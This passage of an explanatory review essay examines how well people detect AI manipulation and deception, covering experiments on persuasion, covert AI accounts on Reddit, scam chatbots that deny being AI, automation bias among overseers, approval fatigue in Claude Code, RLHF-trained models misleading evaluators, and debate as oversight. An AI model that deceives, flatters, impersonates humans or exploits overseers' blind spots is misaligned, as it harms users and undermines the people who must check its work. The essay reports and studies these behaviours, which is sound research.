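Only the dismissible warning reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who received this warning. Requiring a written reply did not seem to add anything, though with 30 people per group the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

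Four out of five participants flagged no manipulative messages. People who received the dismissible warning flagged about as few as people who received no help, and when asked afterward, they did not report noticing more manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that recognizing manipulation and resisting it are separate abilities. That may be right, but flags are a doubtful measure of recognition here, because a person who already sees the barking-dog warning has little reason to flag the same message. The later question is better evidence, although it too could have missed a small change.

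The compliance figures include only choices the chatbot had tried to steer. They don't show whether the warning also made people reject good suggestions, so the improvement could have come from greater caution about all suggestions.

The detector's own sensitivity is easier to estimate. For people who received the dismissible warning, it missed an average of 1.3 of the ten planned manipulations and raised an alarm on 4.1 of the other 18 replies. Its d-prime was therefore about 1.9, far higher than people usually achieve when they try to detect human lies unaided. About two thirds of the alarms were correct, but only because more than a third of the replies were manipulative. If one reply in a thousand were manipulative, the same detector would raise roughly 260 false alarms for every correct one, and people would probably start ignoring either the warnings or the assistant.

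### Doubting oneself

Encouraging people to doubt their own judgment may be more useful than telling them to doubt a machine. One test of Maynard's worry about overconfident users is whether people who are more aware that their beliefs may be wrong, a trait called intellectual humility, are harder to mislead.

*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 99 Polish students. Each student read one of three dialogues, written by GPT-4, in which an AI assistant gave advice on exercise and mental health. One dialogue was scientifically accurate, another made dubious claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and the third relied on invented ideas, such as electromagnetic fields from contracting muscles.

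The students rated the accurate dialogue's credibility at 5.3 out of 7 on average, and the other two at 3.7 and 3.4. The gaps are about 1.2 and 1.4 standard deviations, similar to the sensitivity of the quiz takers who received true and false advice from Claude. The students noticed bad content even when it was fluently written. Like the quiz takers, they could compare it with things they already knew.

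More humble students gave lower ratings to the two pseudoscientific dialogues, with correlations of −0.39 and −0.46. The correlation for the accurate dialogue was close to zero. If this pattern is real, humbler students are more sensitive to pseudoscience without being more distrustful of good advice. No warning has yet been shown to produce that combination. But with only 33 students per dialogue, the difference between the correlations could be due to chance. Humbler students may also have known more about health. The study measured humility but did not try to increase it, so it cannot show that teaching people to be humble would protect them.

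About 62% of the students realized that an AI was involved in the dialogue, and humility was unrelated to whether they did. This fits the view that people judge a message mainly by its content, and it means that being better at recognizing machines would not necessarily have helped these students.

### Training and practice

Training has worked better against ordinary misinformation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people. Teaching people about manipulation techniques in advance improved their ability to tell reliable from unreliable information (their sensitivity) without making them distrust everything.

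In another group of five studies, with 7,286 people, participants who learned about emotional manipulation became better at identifying it, but they judged the truth of claims better only if they also received a reminder to think about accuracy. Recognizing an emotional appeal doesn't show whether a claim is true, since people can also use such appeals to support true claims and can state false ones calmly. Most of this research used headlines and social media posts, so the results may not apply to conversations, where a manipulative reply may come between several helpful ones and the chatbot can change its approach when the user resists.

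Practice alone may not help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured how often a language model changed participants' minds when they disagreed with it about an answer. In first trials, the model did so 82% of the time when it was right and 60% when it was wrong. In final trials, the rates were 81% and 78%. The same calculation as for Claude's quiz takers gives a d-prime of about 0.7 in first trials and 0.1 in final trials.

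People therefore did not become better at sorting good advice from bad. They may have become worse, but the first and final trials came from partly different sets of experiments, and the gap between them could be chance. Claude's influence on the quiz takers weakened with repetition, but they may have trusted all of its advice less, whether it was right or wrong.

Having a chatbot correct people's beliefs does not seem to teach them the skill either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in false claims but did not give them a lasting ability to judge new claims themselves. After such a conversation, people know more about the claim they discussed, but they may have learned mainly that the chatbot is convenient to ask.

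One promising way to train people is to show them many conversations with honest and steered assistants, ask them to judge each one, and then tell them the answer. A customer would see how the bookseller's assistant talks when nobody has paid to have it promote a book. Researchers would have to test people afterward on assistants with new instructions, because people may learn the habits of one model, as some of the expert readers of AI text did.

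### Working with a lie detector

If people cannot learn to detect deception well, a machine might do it for them, but they would still have to decide when to believe it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, 373 people read short accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident. Half of the accounts contained lies. Beside each account, participants saw a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector. The researchers had made up these verdicts, which were right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. Participants gave their own verdicts on the same sliding scale, from a confident "deceptive" to a confident "truthful".

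The researchers measured performance by the "area under the curve", or AUC. Suppose someone sets a threshold on the scale and calls every account on the suspicious side a lie. Moving the threshold toward "truthful" catches more lies but also produces more false accusations. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth, which makes it equivalent to the score in a paired test. Because it covers every threshold, AUC measures sensitivity separately from response bias.

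With the accurate detector, participants reached an AUC of 0.76 (d-prime 1.0), compared with 0.90 (d-prime about 1.8) for the detector alone. Participants did far better than the roughly 0.56 that people typically score unaided, though the experiment had no unaided group for direct comparison. With the poor detector, they scored 0.57, about the same as the detector itself.

Participants mostly erred by doubting the detector's accusations. When the accurate detector called an account deceptive, they moved the verdict an average of 17 points out of 100 toward "truthful", but when it called an account truthful, they moved the verdict only 3 points toward "deceptive". They also moved further from accusations the detector made more confidently.

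Part of this pattern would appear even if participants had ignored the detector, because the judgments of a person who believes most accounts will be far from a confident accusation and close to a confident verdict of "truthful". The researchers had also assigned the confidence levels at random, so confident verdicts were no more likely to be right than less confident ones, though participants had no way of knowing that. Participants lost accuracy by resisting accusations, which were usually right, but they lost no more by resisting confident accusations than by resisting less confident ones.

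The researchers found that people who thought they were better than the detector departed from its verdicts more. They also suggest that people hesitate to call someone a liar because a false accusation has negative social consequences. In an earlier experiment described in their paper, a real detector was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

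Reluctance to accuse was a mistake in this experiment because half of the accounts contained lies. Where lies are rare, even a good detector's accusations would mostly be false, so it would be sensible to doubt them.

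## What happens outside the laboratory

In most experiments on machine persuasion, researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot and give it their attention. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that language models changed people's minds about policy more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. If models were this persuasive in ordinary life, we might expect to see the effects in elections and on social media, but so far there is little sign of them. Perhaps people are more alert outside experiments, or perhaps models seldom get the chance to persuade them.

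### Machines against champion debaters

The study covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people and had support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In three of its four experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

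The human experts had good reason to try hard, since the best performers among them could win £1,000. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The 19 canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
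| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The models' main advantage seems to have been volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Those limits also reduced the models' checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and groups of persuaders that made more claims changed opinions more.

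Participants did not know whether their partner was human, and the researchers did not ask them to guess. Many probably guessed it was a machine, since no person can type 294 words in under a second. If so, recognizing the machine did not stop it from persuading them.

Participants also seem to have been poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants felt that the partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05). The quiz takers who judged Claude's advice much better could check it against what they already knew, but few people can do that for dozens of claims about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated fact-checker, and any mistakes it made would also have weakened the correlation, so participants may have noticed somewhat more false claims than the correlation suggests.

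In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21 pence, and a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, and lasting influence would probably require many conversations.

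### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A chatbot that people use every day has many chances to influence them. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much influence such a chatbot has by randomly assigning 3,160 participants to one of three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

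Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The smaller effect may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 0.09 standard deviations between two of them, before any adjustment for participants' earlier opinions. By the same rough calculation, the true effect of hidden persuasion is unlikely to exceed 0.12, a third of the effect of one open conversation.

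These figures do not show whether participants noticed the chatbot arguing. Someone who noticed and ignored it would show no change of opinion, just like someone who never mentioned economic policy.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The simplest explanation is that the subject rarely came up. People ask chatbots for help with emails and recipes far more often than about economic policy, and this chatbot had to wait for them to raise the topic. If one participant in ten did so, and the hidden argument moved each of them by 0.36 standard deviations, as much as the open conversation did, the average over the whole group would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. Hidden persuasion could therefore be as effective as open persuasion when it happens and still have almost no effect overall.

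To test this, researchers could compare participants who raised the topic with the hidden persuader to those who raised it with the ordinary chatbot. They would have to count only the first time each person raised it, because the chatbot's first reply could affect whether the person raised it again.

Having to hide persuasion may also weaken it. If models persuade mainly by making many claims, a chatbot that slips a remark about tariffs into an answer about something else cannot use its main advantage. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, shopping assistants that concealed their intent sold fewer sponsored books. But in the study by Shen and colleagues, where the conversations were about the relevant subject from the start, assistants told to hide their agenda still changed beliefs.

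Fading probably contributed as well. Arguments the hidden persuader made in the first week had much longer to wear off than those in the open conversation, which came after the weeks of ordinary use.

Vigilance is a less likely explanation for most of the gap. Participants in the open conversation almost certainly noticed that the chatbot was arguing with them, yet they changed their minds the most. In *Just the Facts*, conspiracy beliefs still fell by 9.1 points when people were told that an AI would try to persuade them. The fall was 1.8 points smaller than without the announcement. This difference was not statistically detectable, though the true difference could be as large as about 6 points.

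People may resist more when they discover a concealed aim than when the attempt to persuade them is open. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, reading the chatbot's hidden instructions roughly halved its effect. But many of Kalla's participants would have had to discover the aim themselves. Roughly 15% of shoppers reported bias when the assistant concealed its intent. If the same share of Kalla's participants noticed the aim and ignored everything the chatbot said about the policy, the average effect would fall by about 15%. The hidden persuader's effect was actually 91% smaller than that of the open conversation.

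### Undisclosed machines on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the system worked. For some replies, other language models first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The system then wrote 16 candidate replies, had a language model pick the best in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay.

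The posters award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. The comments therefore persuaded people outside a laboratory, although the posters had volunteered to have their minds changed. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the AI comments changed minds more often than human ones did, and that users did not know they were dealing with AI.

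The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment was over, and the moderators told the users on April 26. Reddit then banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The accounts had evidently aroused too little suspicion to end the experiment early, but some users may have suspected that the comments came from a machine and simply scrolled past them.

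Jaidka and Ahmed analyzed the 1,532 comments that moderators later released and found that the AI claimed a personal identity in 43% of them. Some accounts claimed professional expertise or presented themselves as trauma survivors. A reader who believed such a comment was wrong about both the writer's life and whether the writer was human, and had no way of knowing that the writer was part of an experiment. Levine's advice to compare a message with known facts would have helped little, because a stranger's life story is almost impossible to check.

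Jaidka and Ahmed found that the comments appealed to authority more often than human counterarguments on the forum, were more adversarial, and relied more on outside sources and less on personal experience. But the 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so readers usually saw only one of them in a discussion. Like players of the detective game, they saw too little to notice a pattern. Someone who looked up an account's history would have found about 46 comments on average, which might have given contradictory accounts of the user's life.

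### Companions and flatterers

On Reddit, the AI accounts pretended to be people. Users of AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners, normally know they are talking to a machine. But the company may profit when they stay longer, and a companion can try to keep them talking without making any false statement about the world, for instance by telling a user who says goodnight that it will miss them. Research cited in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) found that emotional appeals when users say goodbye can prolong conversations.

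A user who stays may still have noticed the tactic. To find out, researchers would have to ask companion users what they thought the appeal was for, and whether they would have reacted the same way if they had known that it kept customers online. The same paper cites user research in which people regarded some manipulative chatbot behaviors as ordinary assistance. Those users may have understood what the chatbot was doing but not considered it manipulation.

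Enjoyment is also an unreliable guide. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk on research at the AI Security Institute, describes studies that followed people over time and found that they came to want more AI companionship while enjoying it less. People became most attached to systems that were moderately relationship-seeking. It would be interesting to know whether they found the more insistent systems suspicious or merely tiresome, since more insistent persuasion was also easier to notice in the shopping experiments.

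People have even less reason to suspect flattery, because they want to believe it. Jaidka and Ahmed summarize a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which leading models endorsed users' actions substantially more often than human respondents did. The endorsements made users more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a damaged relationship.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister, and the chatbot says their anger was justified. The user can't easily tell whether it would have told the sister that her anger was justified too. They could easily test this by asking it to judge the quarrel from her side, but people seldom feel a need to check when they have just been told they are right.

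### A week of texting with a stranger

In romance-baiting scams, criminals spend weeks or months befriending or romancing a victim by text before persuading them to put money into a fake investment. Building this trust is slow, which makes it attractive to automate. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around such operations, many of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and gained their trust, while more senior staff took the money. The interviews also indicated that scam organizations already used language models widely.

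To see whether a model could build trust on its own, the researchers told 22 participants that they would text two people for a week. One was a human operator and the other was a language model that imitated human texting habits. Participants trusted the model more. About ten of them (46%) did what the model asked, compared with about four (18%) for the human.

*AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026), a news report on the simulated scam, says that participants were asked to download an app and that they sent about 80% of their messages to the chatbot. People who suspected a scam would probably not have written to it so often, though a partner that always answers will attract more messages anyway. The participants had joined a study and had no savings at stake, so agreeing to download an app was a much smaller step than sending a stranger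 money.

Asking a chat partner whether it is an AI would not protect a victim. Gressel and colleagues found that models from all the major companies they tested denied being AI when asked directly. Three safety filters, which scan conversations for harmful content, flagged none of the scam dialogues. The researchers attribute this to messages that look harmless, such as a question about how someone's day went. A person reading the conversation has the same difficulty, because the harm lies in the purpose of the friendship, which the victim may discover only when trying to withdraw the money.

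A scammer doesn't have to fool the average person. Workers in scam operations message large numbers of strangers, question those who reply about their money and circumstances, and drop the unpromising ones. If 999 people out of 1,000 ignore the message and one loses $100,000, the scam has succeeded. Gressel and colleagues report that individual losses to human-run scams often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so human judgment already fails badly in some cases without AI.

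### Why mass persuasion is hard to see

An election campaign, by contrast, gains little from deceiving one voter in a thousand. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power measured in experiments does not carry over to politics and social media. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost heavily. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had changed many minds late in the race, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. In key races, however, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

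A few campaigns used chatbots to text voters, which is closer to what the experiments tested. One reported that only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns were trying AI texting partly to hear from more voters, so persuasion was not always the purpose.

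The reply rate alone could explain the missing effect. If a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 1,700 reply. Even if the chatbot moved each of them by 12.9 points (the models' average in the debating study), the average opinion across all 100,000 would move by only about 0.2 points. Nobody could detect that change in an election where the polls were off by four points. The lack of a visible swing is therefore good evidence against a large overall effect, but it doesn't show that people who talk to persuasive chatbots outside experiments resist them better.

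The advertisements are even weaker evidence, partly because viewers cannot argue with them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in which conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than single messages, depending on the model. The party that spent the most may also have lost for reasons that no advertising could overcome.

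Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks that getting people's attention is the hard part, much as Mercier does. The costs support this view, because a model can write arguments for almost nothing but a campaign still has to pay to put them in front of voters. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

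Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for an experiment probably hold weaker opinions, and that they treat the AI as a trusted source. The debating study offers some evidence against the second point, because participants had not been told that their partner was an AI. It offers less evidence against the first, because although the models' lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, everyone in those subgroups had volunteered.

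Nobody has to win the attention of people who already use chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that these conversations can shift their views. Kalla's experiment is the best test so far of what a company could do with these users. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. Still, a shift of one percentage point could decide a close referendum if it were real, lasted until the vote and affected everyone who used a popular assistant. A company could also have its chatbot bring up politics unprompted, but users would be more likely to notice.

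Ignoring a campaign's text message offers some protection against manipulation but requires no skill at detecting it. A voter who deletes every message from an unknown number has an extreme response bias and no sensitivity. Ignoring messages works well against strangers, and it may be much of the reason covert influence on social media achieves so little.

It does not help someone who has started the conversation. The bookseller's customer asks for a recommendation, so the assistant can suggest the sponsored novel without waiting eight weeks for the subject of books to come up. As far as opportunity is concerned, results from shopping experiments are therefore more likely to hold in ordinary life than results from political ones.

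### The cases that nobody reports

Influence that nobody notices produces no complaints or news stories, so known cases are a biased sample. The public learned about the Reddit accounts because the researchers revealed them, and victims of investment scams often find out when their money is gone. Neither discovery depended on someone recognizing the persuasion while it was happening.

This weakens one of Tadepalli's arguments. OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns that used its models described five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But clumsy campaigns may be the easiest to catch. If investigators found half of 100 clumsy campaigns but only 5% of 100 skillful ones, their reports would describe 50 clumsy campaigns and five skillful ones. A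 reader would conclude that more than 90% of campaigns are clumsy, when the true figure is half.

The same reports would appear if skillful campaigns did not exist, so a lack of known successes cannot be evidence of hidden ones. Election results and randomized experiments do not depend on anyone noticing or reporting the influence. An election result counts every vote, but it can reveal only large effects. A randomized experiment such as Kalla's can reveal much smaller ones because it compares whole groups.

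Case reports also leave out successful detection. A shopper who realizes that an assistant is pushing a product may close the window and never mention it. Researchers can't calculate a hit rate from these reports because they don't include the total number of manipulative conversations. Complaints about honest assistants also rarely come with proof that the assistants were honest.

Researchers could estimate the hit rate by planting steered conversations among ordinary ones and counting how many users report without prompting. If users reported 50 of 1,000 planted conversations, the hit rate would be 5%, and 200 confirmed reports of real steering would suggest a total of about 4,000 steered conversations. That total would be too low if real steering were subtler than the planted kind. Users would have to agree to the test in advance, which the people on Reddit never did, and agreeing might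 make them more suspicious than usual.

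## What this means for people who oversee AI

Someone whose job is to oversee an AI system has advantages that the bookseller's customer lacks. Looking for problems is part of the job, and they may be trained to do it. They can often read the system's instructions, the record of what it did, and thousands of its conversations. But they also have to review many cases, few of which contain a real problem, and they may have to judge work they could not have done themselves.

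*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions for an overseer. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and intervenes when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets goals and reviews overall results. An employee who approved every book recommendation before it reached the customer would be in the loop but see little more than the customer does. An auditor who compared a month of recommendations with the bookseller's contracts would be over the loop and could find the sponsor without reading any conversation closely.

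### Which findings carry over

Telling people to look for deception does not make them good at detecting it. The judges in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis and the visitors to the Italian science festival were all looking for lies, yet they did only slightly better than chance. An overseer who judges a model by how it sounds will probably do no better. An overseer's suspicion is also weak evidence that a case is bad when only one case in a thousand is.

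Findings about people who never thought to be suspicious are less likely to carry over to overseers. The shoppers studied by Salvi and colleagues were very reluctant to say anything was wrong, and an overseer's instructions should reduce that reluctance. The shoppers also had little at stake, while an overseer may have to answer for a mistake.

Knowing the subject should help overseers, as it helped the quiz takers who received true and false advice from Claude. It helps less when the work is beyond the overseer's expertise or there is too much to check.

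### Deferring to the machine

An overseer's suspicion may also fade after a long run of correct output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People with this bias overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. The system doesn't have to be strategic, but a strategic system could exploit the bias by giving correct answers except in the few cases where a wrong one serves its goal.

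Someone who makes a wrong decision with a machine's help might have made the same mistake without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes how to isolate the machine's influence by counting the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect in medicine. They had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggestion, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

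| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the scans right when the suggestion was wrong. But the researchers supplied the suggestions, and no patient depended on the answers. A real product that was wrong this often would probably lose its users' trust.

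Findings from other research differ on how much experts are affected. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own. This suggests that some automation bias in experiments comes from a lack of effort, although the radiologists still showed a large effect on a familiar task.

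In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favorable attitude toward AI also corrected fewer. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, while explanations from the system do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Overseers are therefore likely to defer most on the hardest cases, where their own judgment would be most valuable if they could form one.

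*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested simple aids for people who oversee AI. In both, participants knew that a model was right most of the time but not always. In the first, 192 people judged a version of GPT-4's answers to hard questions, 75% of which it answered correctly. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the second, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Looking up an answer is not an independent check if people search mainly for support for what the model told them.

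### Clicking "approve"

Ordinary users become overseers when AI agents act on their computers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

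Since most commands are safe, a high approval rate doesn't prove people are careless. To find out what they miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

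Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands. If they refused 3% of them, the rate at which real users refuse requests of any kind, their d-prime was about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. They would then be better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones than people usually are at telling lies from truths, but extremely reluctant to refuse. With the same sensitivity and no such reluctance, they would have caught about 65% of the dangerous commands but also refused 35% of the safe ones, which would make the agent impractical to use.

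The testers may have become more willing to approve without becoming worse at recognizing danger, but this is only a guess because their false-alarm rate is unknown.

People pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions. When Claude Code presents plans for approval, users reject 39% of them. Many of these rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a safety concern, but they show that people read the plans. Many users also choose to oversee less, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

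Anthropic's alternative is an automated check that reviews each action and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%) and did as well late in a session as early on. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check let through, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%. If people and the check made mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Commands that get past the check therefore seem to be harder for people to recognize too.

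Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Data from real use also favor the automated check but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose the mode themselves, so the sessions may have differed in other ways.

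### Answers that win approval

People also oversee AI during development, when developers use human ratings to train a model. If the raters make predictable mistakes, training can teach the model to exploit those mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict human approval, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly.

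The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They had people judge answers from before and after this training. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide, with the passage in front of them. For the programs, ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes and could run their own tests. All earned more for correct judgments.

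| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, training signal made for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general training signal | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training made the models hardly any more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. For questions with the task-specific signal, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. If about half of the answers were right, greater willingness to approve would not explain this rise by itself, because evaluators would make more mistakes on wrong answers but fewer on right ones. The training seems to have also made evaluators worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

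Comments from the evaluators suggest how training made the model's wrong answers harder to detect. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, it argued consistently and invented more convincing quotations and statistics. Its wrong programs were also harder to read and often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote, while the earlier wrong programs usually failed the first one. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs, so a drop in effort does not explain the errors they missed.

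Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from them, and the model that scored the answers was not given the passages. The model being trained could therefore improve its score only by sounding right. Chandna and colleagues repeated the question-answering training with the general signal, using a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model gaining reward while becoming less accurate.

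This is a strong objection to the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but a weaker one to the experiment's findings about overseers. Whatever made the models so convincing, the evaluators had the passage in front of them and still accepted most of the wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the experiment, and they accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

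*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its responses received the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also made more unverified claims, used more vague wording and paltered more (misled with true statements). The bookseller's assistant could in principle acquire its habits this way, without any instructions for an auditor to find.

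### Judging a debate

An overseer who can't judge an answer directly may be able to judge a debate about it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim will be harder to defend than a true one when the other system is looking for its flaws.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people in five experiments. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the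 debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser instead argued for one answer, sometimes the wrong one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Combining several judges' votes, with some weighted more than others, gave the best results, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

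Debate improved judges' accuracy, which is encouraging, but they still chose correctly between the two sides only 57.6% of the time. That is a d-prime of 0.27, about the same as for detecting human lies. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and if that was the sample size, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. Debate seems to have corrected mistaken beliefs without making people good judges of the subject.

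Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered. Accuracy on these rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the test gave no evidence that the increase was more than chance.

Earlier results on debate are mixed. Carro and colleagues describe experiments in which short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they could not read in full. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, perhaps because they could then quote it against each other. When debaters and judges had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, though the judges in that comparison were language models. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at classifying answers.

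More capable debaters may not solve the problem. Recchia and colleagues cite research in which stronger models advising without an opponent made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with the models more whether the models were right or wrong. A debate opponent should counteract this, but if a mistaken judge can reward a persuasive debater during training, both sides will learn to argue in whatever way that judge finds convincing.

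### Reasoning that stops mentioning shortcuts

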